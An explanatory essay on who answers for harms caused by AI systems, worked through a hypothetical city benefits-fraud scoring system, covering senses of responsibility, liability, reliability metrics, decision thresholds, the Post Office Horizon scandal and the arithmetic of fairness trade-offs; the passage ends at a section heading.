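# Who answers for AI failures, biases and harms: responsibility beyond technical reliability

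## What it can mean to be responsible for an AI system

Responsibility for artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who must answer, and in what way, when an AI system harms someone. Assigning it is difficult partly because different people design a system, buy it and act on its output. Engineers can make a system more reliable, so that it gives the right output more often under stated conditions, which usually reduces harm. They can also make it more transparent, so that people can find out how it works. But some harm remains, and neither reliability nor transparency settles who owes the injured person an explanation or compensation.

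In a hypothetical case, a city that pays benefits to its poorer residents buys a system from a software firm to detect fraud. The system scores 100,000 claims a year and flags the suspicious ones. A caseworker reviews each flag and confirms or dismisses it, and when she confirms one, the payments stop. One claimant who has done nothing wrong loses her payments this way and cannot pay her rent. The firm is the developer ("provider" in EU law). The city is the deployer, because it decided to use the system on other people, and the caseworker is the operator.

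Governments already run similar schemes. In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), compared Child Benefit claims with Home Office travel records to find claimants who had left the country, using data matching without machine learning. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout and confirmed 38% of the matches it investigated as ineligible claimants, compared with 54% in the pilot. HMRC suspended payments to over 8,000 eligible claimants without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions is also testing an AI model to select claims for review, with staff making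 all the decisions. A month earlier, the department had told MPs in a written answer, published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, so its trial does not go quite as far as the city's scheme.

The question "Who is responsible for the claimant's missing rent?" can mean several things, because "responsible" has several senses. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated them in the 1960s with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer labels sense by sense in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, because that was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, because he caused it. He held the winter storms responsible, and in the causal sense a storm can be. Doctors thought him responsible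 for his actions, meaning that he was sane. The courts found him legally responsible, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. Each use of the word is correct, but a listener could accept any one of these statements and reject the next.

*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) adapts Hart's list to AI. It treats the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" as having three blanks. The actor may be a person, an institution or an AI system. The occurrence may be an output of the system, a human decision or omission, or a later consequence. The third blank is the sense of "responsible": causal, role, legal or moral. Hart also had a sense for mental capacity, which Porter and colleagues assume the people concerned have. Filling in the blanks prevents many arguments. For example, the firm may well be responsible for the flag but not for the city's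 rule that payments stop before anyone has spoken to the claimant. The criminal law theorist R.A. Duff, in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, includes a fourth blank, the person or body to whom one is responsible. The caseworker answers to her manager, but it is less obvious that she answers to the claimant.

### Causes and roles

Causal responsibility, the most minimal sense, means having been a cause of the outcome, with no judgement of fault. Porter and colleagues borrow a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The flag, the caseworker's confirmation and the city's rule that a confirmed flag stops payment are together enough to stop the money, but no two of them are enough without the third, so each is a cause. The test also works when another set of conditions would have produced the same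 outcome. If an anonymous tip had led a second team to stop the same payments on the same morning, the claimant would have lost her money even without the flag. The flag would still count as a cause, because its own set of conditions would not have been sufficient without it.

By this test, the firm, the city, the caseworker and the software are all causally responsible for the missed rent, and so perhaps is an employer who filed the claimant's wages late. This broad sense of responsibility is useful to an investigator who wants to prevent the next case, but it does very little to help the claimant work out whom to complain to.

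Role responsibility means the tasks and duties that come with a position. Hart used "position" broadly enough to include two friends on a mountaineering trip who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. The contract between the city and the firm divides work in much the same way. The firm has to build and test the system and describe its limits honestly. The city has to decide whether to use it, set the rules for acting on a flag, train its staff and correct mistakes. The caseworker has to check each flag against the file. The software also has a task, which is to score claims, but on Porter and colleagues' account it has no duties, because an AI system is neither a legal person nor a moral agent.

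A role can also be badly designed. Porter and colleagues say it should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. If the city tells its caseworker to consider every claim individually but allows her only two minutes per flagged claim, her role fails at least the third of these tests, and whoever designed the job is responsible for that failure.

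### Legal liability

To be liable is to be legally bound to pay compensation or face punishment. The city seems unlikely to be punished, because most crimes require intention, recklessness or knowledge as well as a prohibited act. Compensation is more likely, and in common-law countries claimants usually seek it through the tort of negligence, a civil wrong with four elements: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the breach caused her harm, and the harm was within the scope of the duty. If she slipped on wet steps at city hall on her way to complain, the careless handling of her claim would have contributed to her fall, but the city's duty to handle claims carefully would hardly cover that injury.

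The firm has a contract with the city, but outsiders can rely on a contract only in very limited cases. To sue the firm in negligence, the claimant would have to show that it owed her a duty even though she was a stranger to it. If the caseworker was negligent, the law can make the city pay as the caseworker's employer, under the rule of vicarious liability. The city may also have been negligent itself. It is also subject to public law, the body of rules on how public authorities use their powers. Porter and colleagues leave public law out of their scheme, which is a large omission for a city because claimants often start by challenging the decision itself, and they can do that without proving that anyone was careless.

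### Moral responsibility and its conditions

Everyday talk of moral responsibility does not distinguish between attributability, answerability and blameworthiness. An outcome is attributable to someone when it is properly their own doing, through the exercise of their agency. A person is answerable when others can rightly ask them to justify their part in what happened, and blameworthy when they deserve blame for falling short of a moral standard. Philosophers disagree about whether these are separate kinds of responsibility or aspects of one (Demirtas, 2023, *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*). In practice, it is useful to distinguish them, especially answerability and blameworthiness.

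John Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks that legal and moral philosophers have focused too much on blame. He considers a rational being's ability to account for what it did more basic. It can justify an act by showing that the reasons on balance favoured it, or excuse an act they did not favour by showing that it had good reason to be as frightened or confused as it was. The caseworker who stopped the money may have a complete justification, because the file showed undeclared wages and she had no sign that the record was wrong. She is answerable for the decision and can answer for it by giving these reasons, but she deserves no blame. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that people owe their reasons to everyone their actions affect. The claimant is then entitled to hear why her money stopped,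 and an internal report to the caseworker's manager would not be enough.

Porter and colleagues use "accountability" to mean blameworthiness, but in the study of government, and in the political scientist Mark Bovens's well-known definition, it means a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), was accountable in this second sense when he wrote to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee about the Child Benefit exercise, whether or not he deserved blame. Political responsibility is broader. It means answering to the public for how one uses power and, on the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account, also sharing, as a member of a society, the duty to correct its unjust arrangements.

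On most accounts, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they were causally connected to it and had control and knowledge. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces back at least to Aristotle the underlying idea that a responsible agent must be able to grasp what bears on an action and direct their own behaviour. In an example from Demirtas, Suzy pushes open the door of a building and knocks over Billy, who was standing behind it. She caused his injury, but she is not to blame if she lacked control because she was under hypnosis, or lacked knowledge because she could not reasonably have known that anyone was there. Failing to look would not excuse her if she could easily have found out.

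AI systems can make both conditions harder to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of American judges who consulted risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. The city's caseworker is in a similar position if she sees a score without the reasons for it. She may also have little control if her manager reprimands staff who dismiss too many flags.

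Something may still be attributable to the caseworker. Porter and colleagues describe a fictional collision at sea in which a remote operator loses the connection to a crewless ship and cannot steer it away from another vessel. The failure to steer is not attributable to the operator, but failing to alert the other crew would be a different omission, one the operator may have had full control over. Similarly, the caseworker could not have corrected the score, but perhaps she could have telephoned the claimant before confirming the flag.

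The city meets the conditions more clearly. Nobody forced it to buy the system or to stop payments as soon as a flag was confirmed. It could also foresee that some flags would be wrong, because no fraud score is right every time. Whether it is blameworthy depends on what it did with that knowledge. If it ran no trial and gave claimants no quick way to prove their eligibility, it fell short of a standard anyone would expect of a body that controls people's rent money. The firm controlled the design and testing but had little control over the city's rules. It is unclear what the firm knew. A firm that found in testing that its system often flags people with two part-time jobs, and kept quiet, is far more blameworthy than one that told the buyer plainly.

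### How the senses depend on one another

Porter and colleagues set out how the different senses of responsibility depend on one another. Legal liability requires being a cause and having a legal duty. Attributability also requires being a cause. Blame requires attributability and a failure to meet a moral duty or the care that people generally expect of one another. None of these conditions is sufficient by itself, and bad reasoning about AI accidents often comes from treating one as if it were. A caseworker who clicked "confirm" may have been a cause, and checking flags may have been her job, but she may still have done everything that anyone could have asked of her.

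In English private law, a person can also owe compensation without being morally culpable, as Sandy Steel explains in *Culpability and Compensation*. Vicarious liability fits Porter and colleagues' scheme slightly awkwardly, because the conditions of negligence apply to the caseworker and the wrong, but the city may have to pay without having breached any duty itself. A court order for the city to pay the claimant her rent is therefore weak evidence that the city behaved badly.

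Demirtas rejects the first link in the chain, because he holds that consequences make no difference to how much blame a person deserves. Suppose two caseworkers confirm flags without opening the file, and one happens to stop a fraudster's payments while the other stops an honest claimant's. On his view they are equally blameworthy, and neither is to blame for the lost rent, only for the carelessness. He concludes that no one is morally responsible for what AI does. This is one version of the claim that AI opens a "responsibility gap", a harm for which someone ought to be responsible although no one meets the conditions. In practice his position is closer to that of Porter and colleagues than it sounds, since both agree that causing harm is not enough for blame, and Demirtas allows that people can still owe reparation when an AI system causes harm.

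### Malfunction, wrong specification and misuse

How a harm came about affects which of these parties to look at first. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an AI incident in *Name it to tame it* as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of a system leads to harm. The definition covers harm from development and use as well as from malfunction, which is the cause people tend to picture.

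Sometimes the system does malfunction. The Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors were among the causes, along with poor testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims about reliability. In the city's case, a faulty update might scramble the dates in the wage records, so that last year's job shows up as undeclared income. This is clearly a reliability problem, and the natural first question is how the firm tested the update.

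In other cases the system works as specified, but the specification is wrong. In September 1993 an aircraft landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, and its computer-controlled brakes did not work for nine seconds because the braking system had not registered that the plane was on the ground. The plane ran off the end of the runway and caught fire. According to the textbook section *11.2 Reliability requirements*, the inquiry found no errors in the control system, and the software had operated as its specification required. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Communications of the ACM* that this is the normal pattern. In hundreds of software-related accidents over 40 years, she has seen none that was caused by faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. She illustrates the difference between reliability and safety with a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty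 desert and a crowded mall but is safe to fire only in the desert.

The city could make this sort of mistake by ordering a system that flags every claim where declared income differs from the employer's record. Even if the system does this without error, it will flag everyone whose employer files late. The fault lies in what the city asked for, and perhaps in the firm's willingness to supply it. Machine learning makes it harder to tell a wrong specification from a malfunction, because engineers do not write explicit rules for the system to follow. If the contract allows a certain share of wrong flags and the system stays within it, then by the terms of the contract nothing has malfunctioned when an honest claimant is flagged. She has still lost her rent money, and the city accepted that share of errors on her behalf.

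Misuse can change who is responsible even when the software and its accuracy stay the same. The firm might sell its score as a way of deciding which files to read first, and the city's managers might begin to treat a high score as proof. The city then bears more of the responsibility, though the firm keeps some if it could see the misuse coming and did nothing to discourage it.

Real cases mix these kinds. In the HMRC exercise, faulty travel data wrongly suggested that some families had emigrated. But Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not 'adequately consider' impact* reports the auditors' finding that HMRC had also removed a check against employment records because it lacked experienced staff. That check could have shown that a parent was still working in Britain. Better travel data would have spared some of those families, but officials decided to remove the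 check, and they can be asked to justify that decision.

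## What reliability measures and what it leaves unanswered

The city's contract with the firm will probably state how often the system has to be right. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 claims are fraudulent. The system flags 1,800 of them (90%) and misses 200. It also flags 980 of the 98,000 honest claims (1%). It therefore sorts 98,820 claims correctly, an accuracy of 98.8%.

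This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because 98% of the claims are honest and a system that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate. Of the 2,780 claims the system does flag, 980 are honest, so about 35% of its flags are wrong. That share depends on how common fraud is. If only 1,000 claims were fraudulent, and the system still caught the same share of frauds and wrongly flagged the same share of honest claims, it would catch 900 frauds and flag 990 honest claims. More than half of its flags would be wrong, yet its accuracy would rise slightly, to 98.9%.

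Now suppose the firm halves the false-positive rate, the share of honest claims that the system flags, from 1% to 0.5%. Accuracy goes up to 99.3%, and 490 people escape a wrongful flag. This is a real improvement and the city should want it. But the other 490 are exactly where they were before. Someone still owes them an answer about why they came under suspicion and, if a caseworker confirmed the flag, their money. (Whether those 490 come disproportionately from one group of claimants is a separate problem.)

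### Reliability, robustness and calibration

A reliability percentage is incomplete without the conditions it depends on. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. The evidence holds only while those conditions stay much the same. If the firm tested its system on last year's claims and the benefit rules have changed since, the 98.8% applies only to last year. The city also has to decide what counts as a failure. A wrong flag that a caseworker dismisses in two minutes might not count, but one that stops someone's rent money surely does.

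Pan and colleagues also describe how a system can fail even when each part seems to work. An AI maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Something similar could happen at city hall if an old wage record produced a high score and a caseworker took the score as evidence that the record was correct.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change, for example when a large employer switches to new payroll software. Calibration is how closely a system's stated probabilities match what actually happens. Of all the claims that a well-calibrated system scores at 80%, about 80% turn out to be fraudulent. But a system that gave every claim a 2% probability of fraud would be perfectly calibrated in the city's case and still useless, because it would lack what engineers call discrimination, the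 ability to separate fraudulent claims from honest ones.

### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

These measures matter even more for AI agents, which use tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out tasks in several steps. An agent can delete a file or refund the wrong customer on the way to a correct answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering and divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made some tools fail and changed the data format. They also asked each agent afterwards how confident it was in its work.

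The measure of outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Succeeding in four of five runs gives only (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, since it is perfectly consistent, so a buyer needs to see the success rate as well. The robustness measure is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% when someone rewords its instructions scores 0.75.

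Predictability combines calibration and discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtracting the result from 1. They keep safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The researchers found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose a great deal. On the general assistant tasks, reliability barely improved. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules. In customer service, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers tested only two sets of tasks and used a language model to judge safety, so the exact scores deserve some caution.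 The gap between being able to do a task and doing it every time still seems well supported.

That gap matters more when no one checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable working alone. They also warn against treating a good reliability score as sufficient for deployment.

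### Where to set the threshold

The city's system gives each claim a score, and someone has to decide how high a score must be to trigger a flag. Suppose the scores are well-calibrated probabilities, and let p be the probability that a given claim is fraudulent. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (a wrong flag) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (a missed fraud), and assume that correct decisions cost nothing.

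If the city flags the claim, it makes a mistake only when the claim is honest, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the claim alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. The table gives the threshold for three ratios, and the result for two claims.

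| Cost of a wrong flag to cost of a missed fraud | Flag when p exceeds | Claim with p = 0.6 | Claim with p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:1 | 0.8 | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| 1:1 | 0.5 | Flag | Leave alone |
| 1:4 | 0.2 | Flag | Flag |

A system can therefore treat the same person in opposite ways without any change in its reliability. The formula also shows why calibration matters. If only 60% of claims scored at 0.85 are fraudulent, a city that chose the 4:1 ratio will flag people it meant to leave alone.

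Tests can give the city some of the information it needs to choose its ratio, such as how much money an average missed fraud loses and how many wrongly flagged claimants fall behind on their rent. But tests can't determine how many missed frauds are as bad as one eviction. The right ratio also depends on what a flag does. If a flag only prompts a telephone call, a wrong one does little harm and a low threshold may be reasonable. Under the city's rule, a confirmed flag stops payment at once, so each wrong flag does much more harm.

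The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that accepting any scientific hypothesis involves a value judgement. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought people should want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

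Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this and answered that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey's division of labour is attractive for the city, because the firm would supply the scores and elected officials would set the threshold, but it can easily fail in practice. If the firm delivers the system with a threshold of 0.5 and nobody at city hall changes it, the city has treated stopping an honest person's rent money as exactly as bad as missing one fraud, probably without anyone there having considered whether it is.

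### Reliability as a reason for belief

The caseworker cannot see how the system arrives at its scores. She may still have good grounds for believing them, according to computational reliabilism, a theory that the philosopher Juan Durán developed with Nico Formanek. It holds that people are justified in believing a computer's result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies the theory to medicine. In its example, hospital staff can justifiably believe that a chemotherapy dose is right because a reliable system calculated it, even if nobody can follow the calculation. The evidence that the system is reliable comes from outside the algorithm: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of robustness, its record in use, and the judgement of experts.

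A high score on a test set is not enough to make a model reliable. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) discusses a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 on over 1,850 identity photographs to classify people as criminals or non-criminals by their facial features. They reported about 95% accuracy and announced a "law of normality" for the faces of non-criminals. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because good predictions on a chosen set of photographs do not give the categories any scientific value. He compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move.

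Durán and Jongsma concede that even when the theory justifies a belief, it does not justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately for safety, while others would wait for the first symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the prediction, and the data can support either decision. Durán and Jongsma's *Response to our reviewers* likewise describes computational reliabilism as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

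A city caseworker who sees a score of 0.9 may be right to believe that the claim is probably fraudulent. But knowing that the system is reliable is not enough to decide whether to stop the payments today or telephone the claimant first.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that the theory also locates reliability in the wrong place. They think the whole process that leads to someone's belief has to be reliable, including the person. They describe a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this as beyond doubt, whereas someone who knows the robot's limits will look again. The robot also maps radiation, but only from solid objects, so a police officer who doesn't know this could walk into a contaminated laboratory believing it to be safe. By the same reasoning, the firm's test results cannot establish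 how reliable the city's decisions are. Someone would have to test the system together with the caseworkers who use it, at their normal working speed.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the standard for calling a process reliable should rise with the moral stakes. They use a well-known example in which you remember that your bank opens on Saturdays, so you skip Friday's queue and go home. If the worst outcome is a small fine, it seems fair to say that you know the bank will be open. If a missed deposit would be disastrous, you ought to check. Philosophers dispute whether the stakes affect what a person knows or only what she should do. On either view, the caseworker needs better evidence to stop someone's rent money than to set a file aside for a second look.

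### Errors of a strange kind

A harder problem for reliabilism is that an error count doesn't show what the errors are like. Suppose an oncologist gets 950 of every 1,000 judgements right and an AI system gets 990 right. The oncologist judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy, but the system classifies her as ineligible. If only the success rate matters, the system's verdict is better justified.

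The philosopher Paul Humphreys thought this was too hasty. He imagined a man called Roger who identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally says that one is a hippopotamus. A single answer like that would make most people wonder whether Roger knows what a cube is. In a famous experiment, a neural network made a similar mistake when it classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99% confidence, after researchers had altered the photograph in ways people could hardly notice. Other philosophers have since used the term "strange error" for mistakes that seem radically wrong to people and arise from features of the input that people don't notice or would think irrelevant.

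Weighting each mistake by the harm it does accounts for part of this worry. If each of the oncologist's 50 mistakes does one unit of harm and each of the system's 10 does ten units, the system does twice as much harm in total (100 units against 50) despite making fewer mistakes. The rest of the worry is harder to account for this way, because nobody can estimate the harm from a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of yet. Hospitals have also built their checks around long experience of how doctors go wrong.

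*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) accepts that Humphreys's challenge is serious, but argues that such errors occur when a support for reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. The paper's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. The rocket's guidance software came from the earlier Ariane 4, where it had always worked, and it failed when the new rocket's velocity produced a number too large for the space the program had set aside. Formal verification of the code would have found the fault. The argument is convincing for Ariane, where there was a definite mistake to find, but less so for neural networks, because nobody yet has a general way to predict which inputs will cause a bizarre result.

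When an AI system makes a strange error, it is harder to blame anyone, because no one could have foreseen that particular error. But officials who know that these systems sometimes fail in strange ways can still set money aside to repay the people affected, without first finding someone at fault.

### If automation prevents more harm than it causes

A critic might argue that concern for the people a system still harms could itself lead to more deaths. Suppose that over some large number of miles, human drivers would kill 100 people and robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, would kill 20. If regulators keep robotaxis off the road until everyone agrees on who answers for their crashes, 80 more people die each time that many miles are driven. It is hard to see how a tidier allocation of responsibility could justify those deaths.

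Finding out whether robotaxis are safer requires comparing crashes of similar severity, on similar roads, per mile driven. Pan and colleagues show how easily simpler figures mislead. They analysed 479 "disengagements", occasions when a test car left autonomous mode, which Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox recorded in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Ranking the companies by total disengagements gave a different order from ranking them by disengagements per mile. Waymo's rate appeared to fall slightly, but given how much the monthly figures varied, the fall was indistinguishable from chance. The rates for Cruise and Pony AI did fall. Because these figures come from early testing and count disengagements rather than crashes, they can't be used to work out how many lives today's robotaxis save.

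If the critic is right about the numbers, there is a strong case for putting robotaxis on the road, but the company may still owe something to the families of the 20 people its cars kill. Some of those 20 might well have lived if humans had been driving, because software and people make different mistakes. Similarly, a surgeon who saves nine patients in ten still has to explain the tenth patient's death to the family, and doing so doesn't endanger the other nine.

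Investigating a crash and compensating the victims costs money, but the company can usually do both while its other cars keep running. An investigation may also reveal a fault that would cause another crash. The critic's argument does succeed against the more extreme demand that nobody deploy a system until they have settled responsibility for every harm it could do. If the life-saving benefit is as large as in the example, that delay would be very hard to defend. Similarly, if the city's system wrongly accused fewer people than its staff used to, the city would have a good reason to keep it, but would still owe the wrongly accused their money and an explanation.

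### The Post Office Horizon case

The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when institutions take a computer's reliability for granted. The Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, the people who run its local branches, because its accounting software, Horizon, showed money missing from their accounts. Horizon did not use AI. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. In December 2019 a High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, concluded that software errors could have caused such shortfalls.

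Criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, which made these convictions easier to obtain. The presumption has applied since 1999, when Parliament repealed section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. That section required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been working properly, and that any faults had not affected the output, according to a peer's summary in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. Bentham's Gaze's *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* describes how the Post Office relied on it in its prosecutions.

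The legal scholar Stephen Mason blames the Law Commission, which recommended the change. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, says the Commission reasoned from basic breath-testing devices. A presumption of correctness is more plausible for a simple device with one job than for a network of branch accounts. It is also odd that the presumption applies only in criminal cases, where people can be sent to prison. Mayer Brown notes that Parliament repealed the equivalent rule for civil cases in 1995 and that no presumption replaced it.

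Even very reliable software would not have justified the presumption. In an invented example, a system gets 99.9% of 100,000 branch accounts right, and each of the 100 errors appears as missing money. If 100 other branches have had real thefts, half of the 200 apparent shortfalls are false. A prosecutor who picks out branches with shortfalls is selecting the accounts most likely to contain errors. To rebut the presumption, a defendant needed evidence of faults, which the people who ran and maintained the system were best placed to have. Criminal courts normally treat convicting an innocent person as much worse than acquitting a guilty one, which under the threshold formula means requiring a very high probability of guilt. The presumption let prosecutors meet that standard without having to prove that their evidence was reliable.

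Reform has been slow. The peer in the February 2026 debate said that several justice ministers had acknowledged the problem since 2018. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the rule in January 2025 and accepted that courts had wrongly convicted hundreds of people on false evidence from Horizon. An amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence. The law reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on it, and its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) argues that the spread of AI and deepfakes makes such a safeguard more important. In the same month a minister, Lord Stockwood, said that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026) shows that the bill became law in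 May, but this alone does not show that the presumption has gone.

A software fault also explains only part of what happened to the subpostmasters, because people at the Post Office chose to prosecute and lawyers presented the evidence in court. The public inquiry into the scandal has made recommendations, and the government maintains a dashboard of them, updated in October 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry*, 2026). The Department for Work and Pensions, which is now testing AI on benefit claims, prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports criticism of the department's delay in reviewing those cases. *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* (Rose, 2026) reports that the board advising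 on compensation is concerned that legal regulators may not have the powers they need to investigate the lawyers.

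## Bias and the choice of which errors to reduce

The city's system flags 980 honest people a year, and some groups may be overrepresented among them. Suppose half of the 100,000 claimants are under 40, and 3% of their claims are fraudulent, compared with 1% of older claimants' claims. That makes 1,500 frauds among younger claimants and 500 among older ones.

The system performs equally well for both groups on two common measures. It catches 90% of the fraud in each group (recall), and 64.7% of its flags in each are correct (precision). But it wrongly flags 1.5% of honest younger claimants (735 of 48,500), compared with 0.5% of honest older ones (245 of 49,500).

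If a councillor tells the firm to "remove the bias", the firm can correctly reply that there is none, because a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups. The younger claimants can also correctly reply that they are three times as likely as the other group to be falsely accused.

### Why the equalities conflict

The gap follows from arithmetic. Take a group with N claims, of which a share p is fraudulent. Write TPR for recall (the true-positive rate), PPV for precision (the positive predictive value) and FPR for the false-positive rate. The system catches TPR × p × N frauds. For each correct flag it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the number of honest claims, (1 − p) × N, gives

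FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

In the city's case, the last two factors multiply to 0.49 for both groups. The first factor is 0.0309 for younger claimants and 0.0101 for older ones, which gives false-positive rates of 1.5% and 0.5%. If two groups have different fraud rates, a system that wrongly flags anyone cannot have the same precision, recall and false-positive rate for both groups. As the table shows, the city can equalize any two of the three.

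| What is equal | Honest people flagged (younger / older) | Frauds caught (younger / older) | Flags that are correct (younger / older) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 735 / 245 | 90% / 90% | 65% / 65% |
| Recall and false-positive rate (1%) | 485 / 495 | 90% / 90% | 74% / 48% |
| Precision and false-positive rate (0.5%) | 240 / 245 | 29% / 90% | 65% / 65% |

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out this formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that the tool's errors harmed Black defendants more. In the data, the reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. If the score had the same precision and recall for both groups, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times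 as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They wanted the scores to be calibrated within each group. They also wanted fraudulent claims (in the city's terms) to have the same average score in both groups, and honest claims likewise. Call those averages f and h. Calibrated scores in a group add up to the number of frauds in it, so the group's average score is p:

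p × f + (1 − p) × h = p, and therefore h = (1 − f) × p/(1 − p).

If fraudulent claims have an average score of 0.7 in both groups, honest claims average 0.009 for younger claimants and 0.003 for older ones. Both averages can match across the groups only if the groups have the same fraud rate, or if the system never makes a mistake and scores every fraudulent claim 1 and every honest claim 0.

So someone has to choose which measure to equalize, and as with the threshold, testing cannot settle the choice. Equal precision suits a caseworker, who can then treat every flag alike. Equal false-positive rates are easier to defend to honest claimants, who lose their rent money when a flag is wrong. But in this example, switching from equal precision to equal false-positive rates shifts 250 wrongful flags from younger people to older people and leaves the total at 980.

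The city can also change what happens after someone is flagged. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) distinguishes learning a fair model from making just decisions. Chouldechova (2016), an earlier version of the COMPAS paper, similarly notes that a score free of predictive bias may still have a disparate impact, depending on how and where people use it. Having caseworkers phone flagged people before stopping their payments would help both groups, and seems a better first step than arguing over which group should have more of the wrong flags.

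### What the system predicts, and from which records

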